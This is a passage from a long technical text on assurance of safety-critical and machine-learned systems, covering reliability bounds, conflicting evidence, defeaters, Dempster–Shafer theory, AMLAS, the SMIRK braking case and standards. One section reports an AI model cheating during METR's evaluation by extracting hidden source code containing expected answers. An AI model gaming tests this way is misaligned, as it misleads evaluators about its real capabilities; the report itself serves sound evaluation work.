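| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the two middle columns, the bound never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs without failing. The expert has given no reason to think the failure probability is below the limit, so the worst prior gives no weight to lower values. In the last column, she also believes the system may have no faults, perhaps because it is very simple and someone has formally verified it. Every success makes that more likely, so the bound can keep falling.

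The figures depend on two assumptions, that the demands are typical of real use and that someone would notice every failure. Littlewood and Wright's example shows how much the second can matter.

The worst-case prior for one measure may not be the worst case for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that borrowing a worst-case prior from a different measure can only err towards optimism, because no prior can give a worse answer than the one that is worst for the measure being assessed. An assessor therefore has to find the worst-case prior again for each new claim.

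Later work uses more of what an expert can justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) allow for failures during testing and let an expert give probabilities for several ranges of the failure probability. They find the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the software will handle a given number of future demands correctly. As the ranges narrow, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a full prior.

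*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) covers systems with two redundant channels. It starts from the assessor's confidence that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would, so the assessor doesn't have to assume independence outright.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the conservative approach to tests whose results may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conservative result. A thousand successful demands that all resemble one another may therefore justify much less confidence than the table suggests.

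## Conflicting and missing evidence

Truth averaging is replacing differing reports with their mean, as if the mean were itself a finding. Suppose two test reports differ on how often the carmaker's detector misses a pedestrian at long range. One gives 1%, which meets the carmaker's target of at most 2%, and the other gives 9%, which does not. The mean is 5%, but if one team tested by day and the other at night, 5% describes neither situation.

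A weighted mean can instead give the detector's overall miss rate. If a quarter of the pedestrians the cars meet appear at night, the detector misses 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3% of all pedestrians. This calculation requires knowing what share of pedestrians appear at night, and the detector still misses 9% of the pedestrians who appear then.

### Working out why two reports differ

The gap might be due to chance. If each team filmed 100 pedestrians, the reports record one miss and nine, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. If each team filmed 1,000, the reports record 10 misses and 90, and chance is no longer a credible explanation. The engineers then compare the provenance of the two reports.

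| What they compare | What the records might show | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One team tested by day, the other at night | Split the claim |
| Method | One team counted a detection after one frame, the other after three | Score both sets of recordings the same way |
| Version | One team tested detector 6, the other detector 7 | Reject the older report for claims about detector 7 |
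| Date | One test took place before a technician refocused the camera | Reject that report, or repeat the test |

Splitting the claim gives one about daylight, which the evidence supports, and one about night, which it contradicts. The carmaker could then limit the function to daylight or improve the detector, but it could not keep the original claim about public roads at all hours.

If the engineers reject a report, they should record the reason and keep the report in the evidence graph. They can test the reason by asking whether they would have rejected a favourable report on the same grounds. If they discard the 9% result because the camera was out of focus, they also have to discard any good results from that camera. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, say that accepted safety practice is to investigate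 any unwanted result before deciding to overlook it. The cause may be a mistake by the tester. Engineers may also choose to leave a real flaw in place because correcting it could introduce a worse one, but they need to know the cause before they decide.

If the records do not explain the gap, the carmaker should treat the conflict as unresolved and withhold the claim that the detector meets its target. It can still make a weaker claim that fits both reports, such as that the miss rate is below 12%.

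### Three figures for one AI model

In June 2026, a real conflict arose from the scoring rule alone. METR, a nonprofit research group, tests AI models on software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon", the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

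| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The mean of the three figures is at least 117 hours, but it doesn't correspond to any way of treating a cheating attempt. All three figures come from the same runs, so their errors are not independent and averaging would not cancel them out. The figures also answer different questions. The lowest is too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The highest figure treats finding the answer as the same as working it out, and it is far outside the range in which METR trusts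 its tasks.

The cautious figure depends on the claim. It is the lowest figure if the claim is that the model can do a week's work unaided, and the highest if the claim is that the model is too weak to do something dangerous.

METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement and did not resolve the conflict between them. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude instead that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. This conclusion depends partly on the developer, OpenAI, which supplied the scores and had to approve METR's post. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

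### Recording doubts as defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as a fault in the scoring script, weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater, such as the night report, is evidence against the claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and want developers to document it just as thoroughly.

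Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain how their Assurance 2.0 method handles a doubt:

1. Anyone with a concern adds a doubt to the diagram of the argument, pointing at the claim, evidence or step in question. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
2. Someone investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or turns it into a defeater with a specific claim, such as "the script records a pass for an empty log".
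3. The team builds a small argument, with evidence, for or against the defeater.
4. If the defeater is true, the team corrects the argument or the system, or accepts an insignificant flaw as a "residual doubt". If the defeater is false, it stays in the diagram as a comment, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

Until the team resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", however much other evidence there is. Even a true defeater usually does not make the claim false. A faulty script removes a reason to believe that the detector works, but the detector may still work. An "exact" defeater does make the claim false if it is true, because it is the direct negation of that claim. A false subclaim also makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false. The labels "true", "false" and "unsupported" separate missing evidence from contrary evidence,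 which a single confidence value does not do.

Assurance 2.0 also has a way to mark gaps in an argument. In their original description of the method, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it. The argument can then develop while the gap stays visible in the diagram.

Residual doubts need to be limited in number as well as severity. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software checks that a tool cannot decide and a person reviews by hand. Each review carries a small risk of error, so ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. The weakest-link rule would treat both cases the same.

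*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to measure confidence by reporting how many of the known defeaters a team has resolved, for example nine out of ten. This score is not a probability, and the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The score is the same whether the open defeater is a spelling mistake or the failure at night, and it excludes any defeater that nobody has thought of.

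### Dempster–Shafer theory

The carmaker's doubt of 0.30 about its monitor could come from trials in which the monitor failed or from having too few trials. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, represents the two situations differently.

The engineer lists possibilities of which exactly one is true, then divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of them. For the monitor, the possibilities are "good" and "bad". Suppose the engineer assigns 0.70 to "good", 0.10 to "bad", and the remaining 0.20 to the set of both, which favours neither. Belief in a claim is the total mass on the sets that guarantee it, so belief in "good" is 0.70. The plausibility of a claim is one minus the belief in its denial, so the plausibility of "good" is 0.90. With no evidence, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

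Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. The engineer multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. Some pairs share nothing, so they contradict each other. The rule discards those products and rescales the rest. If K is the total of the discarded products, the combined mass on a set A is

m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) for all pairs B and C whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

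Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published a famous objection in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient. One puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour, and the other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The possibilities exclude one another, so the products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
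| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumour |

The contradictory products add up to K = 0.9999. The only remaining product is 0.0001, for a tumour, and dividing it by 1 − K gives 1. The rule therefore makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault, because each doctor put exactly zero on the other's diagnosis, which rules it out. If both doctors are entirely reliable, only a tumour is left, and Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same zeros. Shafer's remedy is to discount a source that may be wrong. If an engineer treats each doctor as 90% reliable and moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three diagnoses", the rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to a tumour, and leaves 5% uncommitted.

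This reply is sound, but it makes the result depend heavily on a reliability figure that somebody has to justify. Averaging the two opinions without any discount gives 49.5% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to a tumour, so here the mean does better than Dempster's rule. But neither result shows which doctor is right. The most useful number for a reviewer is probably K. A value of 0.9999 is a good reason to ask whether the doctors examined the same patient, but rescaling hides it unless the program reports it separately.

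### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the 1990s, simplifies this approach for claims that are either true or false. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one, plus a base rate a, the probability assumed before any evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give formulas for forming an opinion from r observations in favour and s against:

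b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 500 in favour and 500 against, it is about (0.499, 0.499, 0.002). With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions have an expected probability of 0.5, but an engineer should run a test in the first case and find out why the results conflict in the second.

Herd and colleagues turn a whole assurance argument into a calculation of this kind. Every claim and item of evidence has an opinion. Every link has two, one for how far the conclusion follows if the support is true and one for if it is false. A different operation then applies to each type of argument:

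| How the supports relate to the claim | Operation |
|---|---|
| The claim needs all of them | Multiplication |
| Any one of them is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent of "or" |
| Independent evidence about the same claim | Cumulative fusion, which reduces uncertainty |
| Dependent evidence about the same claim | Averaging fusion |

In Herd and colleagues' example, the top claim needs two subclaims. One subclaim has two independent lines of support, but the second line has no evidence, so its opinion is (0, 0, 1). Fusing it with the first line changes nothing, which is sensible because missing evidence is not evidence against a claim. A mean that scored the empty line as zero would halve the result. When every available item of evidence has full belief, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because they assign a belief of 0.95 to each link. With more realistic evidence, the top claim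 has belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

The method deals less well with missing evidence for a necessary support. If both base rates are 0.5, Jøsang's multiplication rule gives this belief that two independent claims x and y are both true:

b = bₓ × b_y + (bₓ × u_y + uₓ × b_y) / 3

Suppose one supporting claim has an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05) and the other has no evidence. The formula gives a belief of 0.32 that both are true, whereas the weakest-link rule and multiplying the Dempster–Shafer beliefs would both give zero. The formula preserves the expected probability, and the base rate for two claims together is only 0.25, so it converts some of the uncertainty into belief. An engineer who reads belief as the amount of support from evidence would therefore overestimate the support for the two claims together.

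Even specialists can confuse ignorance with disbelief. When Herd and colleagues vary the opinion on an assumption, they label one case "Full Uncertainty" but give it the values (0, 1, 0), which mean total disbelief. They acknowledge that the method's multiplication and cumulative fusion assume independent evidence, although several measurements often use the same dataset or AI model. They also acknowledge that engineers have to supply more opinions about links as the argument grows.

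### What Graydon and Holloway found

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used a weighted average. They tried to reproduce each method's example and then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. The other three could not be tested this way because their papers offered no example suitable for changing.

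In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway apply a method by Ayoub and colleagues to an imagined system with 21 hazards. The method rates each item of evidence as sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Formal verification, with a sufficiency of 0.80, supports the claim that each of the first 20 hazards has been eliminated. The probability of the last hazard must be below one in a million. A fault tree analysis and a set of tests support the claim that it is, and Dempster's rule combines them into a sufficiency of 0.815. The method then averages the sufficiencies for all 21 hazards, which gives 0.801.

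Now suppose that operating records show the last hazard occurring far more often than the limit allows. Graydon and Holloway give these records a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90:

| | Before the operating records | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency for the last hazard | 0.815 | 0.326 |
| Insufficiency for the last hazard | 0.111 | 0.660 |
| Sufficiency for the top claim | 0.801 | 0.777 |

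The top claim is that all the hazards are under control, but the operating records show that one is not. Yet the claim's score hardly changes, and the method would still accept the argument. This is mainly because the method uses the mean; the weakest-link rule would give a score of 0.326. Dempster's rule also treats the records as one more opinion to set against the tests. Assurance 2.0 would treat them as a rebutting defeater, which the team would have to resolve before making the claim.

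Six of the 12 methods let evidence for one claim hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. For three, the result changed substantially when the analyst merged several hazards into one without changing the system. Graydon and Holloway report that merging 19 of the 21 hazards lowers the mean from 0.765 to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 instead of three. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large drop for a change in labels. In another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

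Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the methods. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The method's ratings differed from the students' by about one point, roughly as much as the students' own ratings differed when they rated the same arguments again. But the researchers had used those students' answers to set up the method, so this was not an independent test. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but none of them had data on whether it did.

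A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does. A flawed method could still be better than unaided judgement, but showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results with a method, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

### The replies

Bloomfield and Rushby overstated the review's findings in 2024 when they wrote that it had found implausible results from all 12 methods. They suspected that the methods failed because they used probability both to find flaws in an argument and to measure its strength, two tasks that Assurance 2.0 keeps separate. In March 2026, they claimed that their newer method is not susceptible to the counterexamples.

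Judging soundness first does deal with the case of the 21 hazards, but it relies on reviewers to catch the problem. If they miss a defeater, the calculation will not reveal it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values for higher claims and recommend them only for comparisons. Comparison is a much more modest use than deciding whether to put a system into service. A method that handles the known counterexamples may still give inaccurate confidence values, so it would still need the tests that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

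### When averaging is right

Averaging works well for repeated measurements of one quantity. Suppose engineers measure the same braking distance nine times, with independent, unbiased errors that have a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.3 metres. The typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so here it is 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 metres. Repetition does not remove bias. If the measuring tape is half a metre too short, the mean will be wrong by about half a metre however many measurements the engineers take.

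Test results can also be pooled if the conditions match. If two daytime trials of the same detector record 12 misses among 1,000 pedestrians and 24 among 3,000, the best estimate of the miss rate is 36 in 4,000, or 0.9%. The plain mean of the two rates, 1.0%, gives the smaller trial too much weight.

Experts' estimates of one quantity can benefit in the same way. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a country fair. Their mean was within about a pound of the true weight of 1,198 pounds. There is a mathematical reason why averaging helps:

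(mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − mean)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. The mean can still be less accurate than the best expert's estimate, and it can be badly wrong if all the experts share a mistake.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts with a good record. Each expert gives a median and a 90% range for every quantity, including some "seed" quantities whose true values the analyst can check. An expert scores well if the ranges are narrow and contain the true values about 90% of the time. The analyst drops experts whose accuracy is too low and averages the rest, weighted by their scores.

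In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a test of the model on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy and narrowness. Equal weights did better on accuracy alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. This is reasonable evidence for pooling experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, although Cooke invented the method and seed questions are an imperfect substitute for the questions that matter.

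In all these cases, the numbers estimate the same quantity under the same conditions, and their errors do not all go in the same direction. The day and night reports do not estimate the same quantity under the same conditions. Neither do the carmaker's four supports, which are separate statements that must all be true.

The carmaker can still average confidence estimates within one support. If three engineers study the same trials and put their confidence in the monitor at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, their mean of 0.70 is a reasonable summary, and the carmaker can then combine it with the other supports by a stricter rule. But if one engineer says 0.20 because she has read a failure log that the other two have not seen, they should read it before anyone calculates a mean.

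## Machine-learned components in vehicles and other regulated products

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. For example, a reviewer can read the few lines that implement the carmaker's rule about restarting the frame count after a damaged frame. The requirement "detect pedestrians" has no such lines because the detector is a neural network. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the network's outputs matched labelled examples. A link from the requirement to the file of weights would be correct, but a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it.

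Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that developers of learned components typically replace a detailed specification with representative data. A reviewer tracing a learned component's behaviour therefore has to follow the data as well as the software.

### From requirement to tested model

The carmaker first has to define "detect pedestrians". In argument templates written for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) replace a claim that a component has some property with a claim that it meets a list of requirements. This step also requires a claim that the list is well-defined, complete and valid. If the list omits wheelchair users, the detector could meet every requirement and still fail to detect them.

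The table follows one requirement through the invented braking example.

| Step | Invented example | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model requirement | Miss at most 2% of pedestrians at long range | The distances and light conditions, what counts as a detection, and the hazard |
| Data requirement | At least a quarter of the scenes at night | The reason for the figure and the model requirement it serves |
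| Collection | Sixty cars filmed in four countries | The drive, date, place, camera and settings, and the rule for discarding scenes |
| Labelling | A contractor drew a box around each pedestrian | The instructions, who or what made each label, and the method for settling disagreements |
| Dataset version | Training set 12 | A hash for each file, the drive it came from, and the changes since version 11 |
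| Training run | Run 308 | The dataset and code versions, settings, random seed and starting weights |
| Model version | Detector 7 | The hash of the weights, the training run, and the score above which an object counts as a pedestrian |
| Test | Replay of the road recordings | The model and dataset versions, the scoring rule, the results for each type of scene, and who had seen the test data |

The labelling method can affect the results as much as the design of the network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a study of a model that analysed images of the eye. Its errors fell by 30% when the three specialists who labelled the images settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

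Starting weights matter because many developers begin with a network that another company has trained. If that company does not say which images it used, the carmaker cannot rule out that they included some of the carmaker's test scenes. The carmaker should also keep the weights file itself, because a second training run on parallel processors can produce slightly different weights even with the same data, code and random seed.

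### Test scenes from the training drives

Suppose the carmaker's engineers cut recordings of their drives into short scenes and randomly split them between a training set and a test set. No file is in both sets, so a comparison of hashes finds no overlap. But a training scene and a test scene from the same drive may show the same pedestrian a few seconds apart, in the same coat and light. The detector can do well on the test scene because it has learned the training scene.

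Suppose 40% of the test scenes come from drives that also supplied training scenes. The detector misses 0.5% of the pedestrians in those scenes and 2.5% in the others. If pedestrians are equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 2.5% = 1.7%, which meets the 2% target. However, the detector fails the target on streets that were not in its training data, where its miss rate is 2.5%.

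A reviewer could confirm that the test report is authentic, its arithmetic is correct and every link from the requirement to the report is in place, and still miss the problem. Finding it requires tracing both datasets back to the drives and looking for a common source. The engineers can prevent it by assigning each whole drive to one dataset before cutting it up. Two drives along the same street on the same afternoon could still be too similar, so the record should include the route and time as well as the drive number.

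### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component while developing it. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a Goal Structuring Notation template for one part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet | The component's safety requirements |
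| 2. Model requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | The requirements, and results from expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three datasets | Data requirements with reasons, the datasets, a log of how they arose, and the results of the checks |
| 4. Training | Trains several models and selects one | The model, a log of decisions, and internal test results |
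| 5. Verification | Has people independent of the developers test the model on unseen data, or prove properties of it | Verification results, and a log that covers how the team kept the data hidden |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | Integration test results, and a log of the errors to expect |

In the third stage, the data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues consider a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A dataset might contain no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that most practical datasets have such gaps, but require the developer to identify them and explain why they do not matter. As an example of poor balance,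 they mention a model for detecting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

Developers train and adjust models on the first of the three datasets and use the second to check whether a candidate is good enough. They never see the third, which another team assembles to make the model fail. If developers knew which scenes it contained, they could adjust the model until it passed those scenes without correcting the general weakness behind the failures.

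Mathematical proof can replace or supplement testing in the fifth stage, but its results may be hard to apply. A proof might show that a network gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this provides little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

In the sixth stage, the developer designs the system to tolerate the model's remaining errors. In one example, a model that is correct on about 80% of single frames takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be correct 94% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss them in the next. The real gain is therefore probably much smaller.

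AMLAS does not supply the whole safety argument. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. It includes a claim that the test platform is sufficiently like the one in the product but does not develop that claim, and the carmaker has to show this similarity when it replays drives on ordinary computers. It requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement but sets no general standard for how strong the results must be.

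It was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change during use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Paterson and colleagues say their work mainly concerns traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

### SMIRK, a published safety case for pedestrian braking

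Few companies publish the safety case for a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), from a Swedish research project, presents an unusually complete example. It applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The researchers published the software and all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS calls for, and warned that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

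In SMIRK, when the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes both networks' checks and a few simple rules. The top safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both missed pedestrians and needless braking. The claim is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

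The project generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team assigned each figure to only one of the three datasets. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model then tested it on 208,884 images in the third dataset.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the anomaly detector |
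|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

These percentages are shares of all images, including some without a pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian, the first row would be 99.9% and 98.0%. Without the anomaly detector, the system produces too many false detections. With it, the system meets all three limits, but the number of misses within 50 metres rises from 165 to 2,927. (Another of the published tables gives 2,972, but that figure does not fit the number of successful detections.)

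Borg and colleagues identify children as the most problematic group, mainly because the network has difficulty detecting small, distant figures. Their breakdown by group also points to a problem much closer to the car. The only adult male in the third dataset, a construction worker, accounts for 92% of the extra misses. The anomaly detector was trained on three figures in ordinary clothes, so it may have rejected him because of his clothing.

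All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. Since each pedestrian figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, about 29,000 of the images at that range should show the worker. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. The overall miss rate of 3.2% does not show this. Under SMIRK's rules, an object that the anomaly detector rejects once stays rejected, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for him at all.

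The tests of the complete system were more reassuring. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for a simple shape. But the 25 scenarios came from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. Even if the team had chosen them at random, 25 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

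Four of these 25 scenarios also used a businessman figure from the training data. The overlap matters less than it would in a test of the network alone, because the team was mainly checking whether the whole system brakes. Still, those four runs show little about how SMIRK handles an unfamiliar person. Readers can notice the overlap only by comparing the list of scenarios with the list of training figures.

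Borg and colleagues name several weak points themselves:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there, so the network saw hardly any of the things that it might mistake for a pedestrian on a real road.
- All pedestrians had the same radar signature and all the shapes had another, which may have affected the results.
- The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.
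- Companies in the project worried about liability, so the team largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what.

The last of these is a deliberate gap in provenance. A reader can follow each change to the software but often cannot tell whose judgement it reflects. The project also published a table linking model requirements to data requirements. The table omits one of the 20 data requirements, that the data include negative examples, and negative examples are the first weakness on the list.

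### Standards for road vehicles

Four documents add to ISO 26262 for machine-learned components or automated driving. Two of them do not apply to the carmaker's braking function, because a human driver remains responsible for the car.

| Document | Edition | Subject | Covers the braking function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards from a function that works as designed but not well enough | Yes |
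| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | No |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | No |

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that could make the function behave dangerously. They test known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer monitors field reports for conditions that nobody had considered. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

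ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, deals most directly with data. It covers data quality and completeness, testing methods, and the evidence needed for an assurance argument. It gives the carmaker a basis for the middle steps of the chain, from data requirements to the training run, for which ISO 26262 has no specific clause. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must confirm, convert or withdraw within a few years.

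According to ISO, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI. If the contractor used a neural network to draw the boxes and checked only a sample by hand, the carmaker would have to rely on the general rules for tools in ISO 26262. It would also have to ask whether the labelling network and the detector share training data, because if they do, both might miss the same pedestrians.

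UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, but sets no pass mark for performance. For monitoring in the field, it uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. If a company claims that its vehicle misses at most one stop sign in a million, and the fleet's records show three in a million, the company has to treat the claim as in doubt even if no accident has occurred. The carmaker could adopt this practice voluntarily.

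ISO/TS 5083 applies to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of the usual driving automation scale, where the system does all the driving under some conditions. It brings together the concerns of the other standards, including the safety case and monitoring after release.

### Record duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these records into legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, have four main duties:

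- **Data governance.** They must manage the choice, origin, labelling and cleaning of data, look for biases and gaps, and use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Technical documentation.** Before selling the system, they must describe how they trained it, where the data came from and how they labelled them. They must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
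- **Logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- **Retention.** They must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the logs under their control for at least six months.

The difference between the two retention periods could matter in an investigation. Suppose a diagnostic program misses a tumour and doctors discover the mistake a year later. The documents describing how the program was tested must still exist, but unless another law requires longer storage, the log of what the program did when it missed the tumour may be gone.

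An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

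The four duties do not directly bind a carmaker that develops a braking function, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their existing approval laws. But the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds rules on AI under those laws, so the duties may still indicate what type-approval authorities will ask for later.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make planned changes, such as retraining a learned component, without a fresh review of each new version. Without this option, a manufacturer might keep selling an old model that it could easily improve. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Congress created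 this option in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

Suppose a company sells software to detect tumours in chest X-rays. Hawkins and colleagues note that such a model may perform differently with different imaging devices. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the model for two more types of X-ray machine if the new version finds at least 95% of tumours on each new type and does no worse on the old ones. If the new version meets these conditions, the company could release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as detecting fractures, would generally need a new review.

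The records have to include failed attempts. If a version that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A regulator who sees only the report on the successful version cannot tell that there were earlier failures. A record of every version's lineage, test dates and test sets would show how many times the company had tried.

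Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned and the original assessment covered does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

### Aviation

Aviation relies more heavily than most industries on tracing requirements to code, and machine learning breaks that traceability. Under DO-178C, developers trace high-level requirements to more detailed ones and then to source code, and test whether the code meets the requirements and does nothing else. A neural network's weights cannot be reviewed line by line against requirements, although the ordinary code that runs the network can.

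SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee's presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists two finished documents, a statement of concerns and a set of definitions. The guidelines, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, were still in preparation in August 2025, and the committee aimed to publish them in June 2026.

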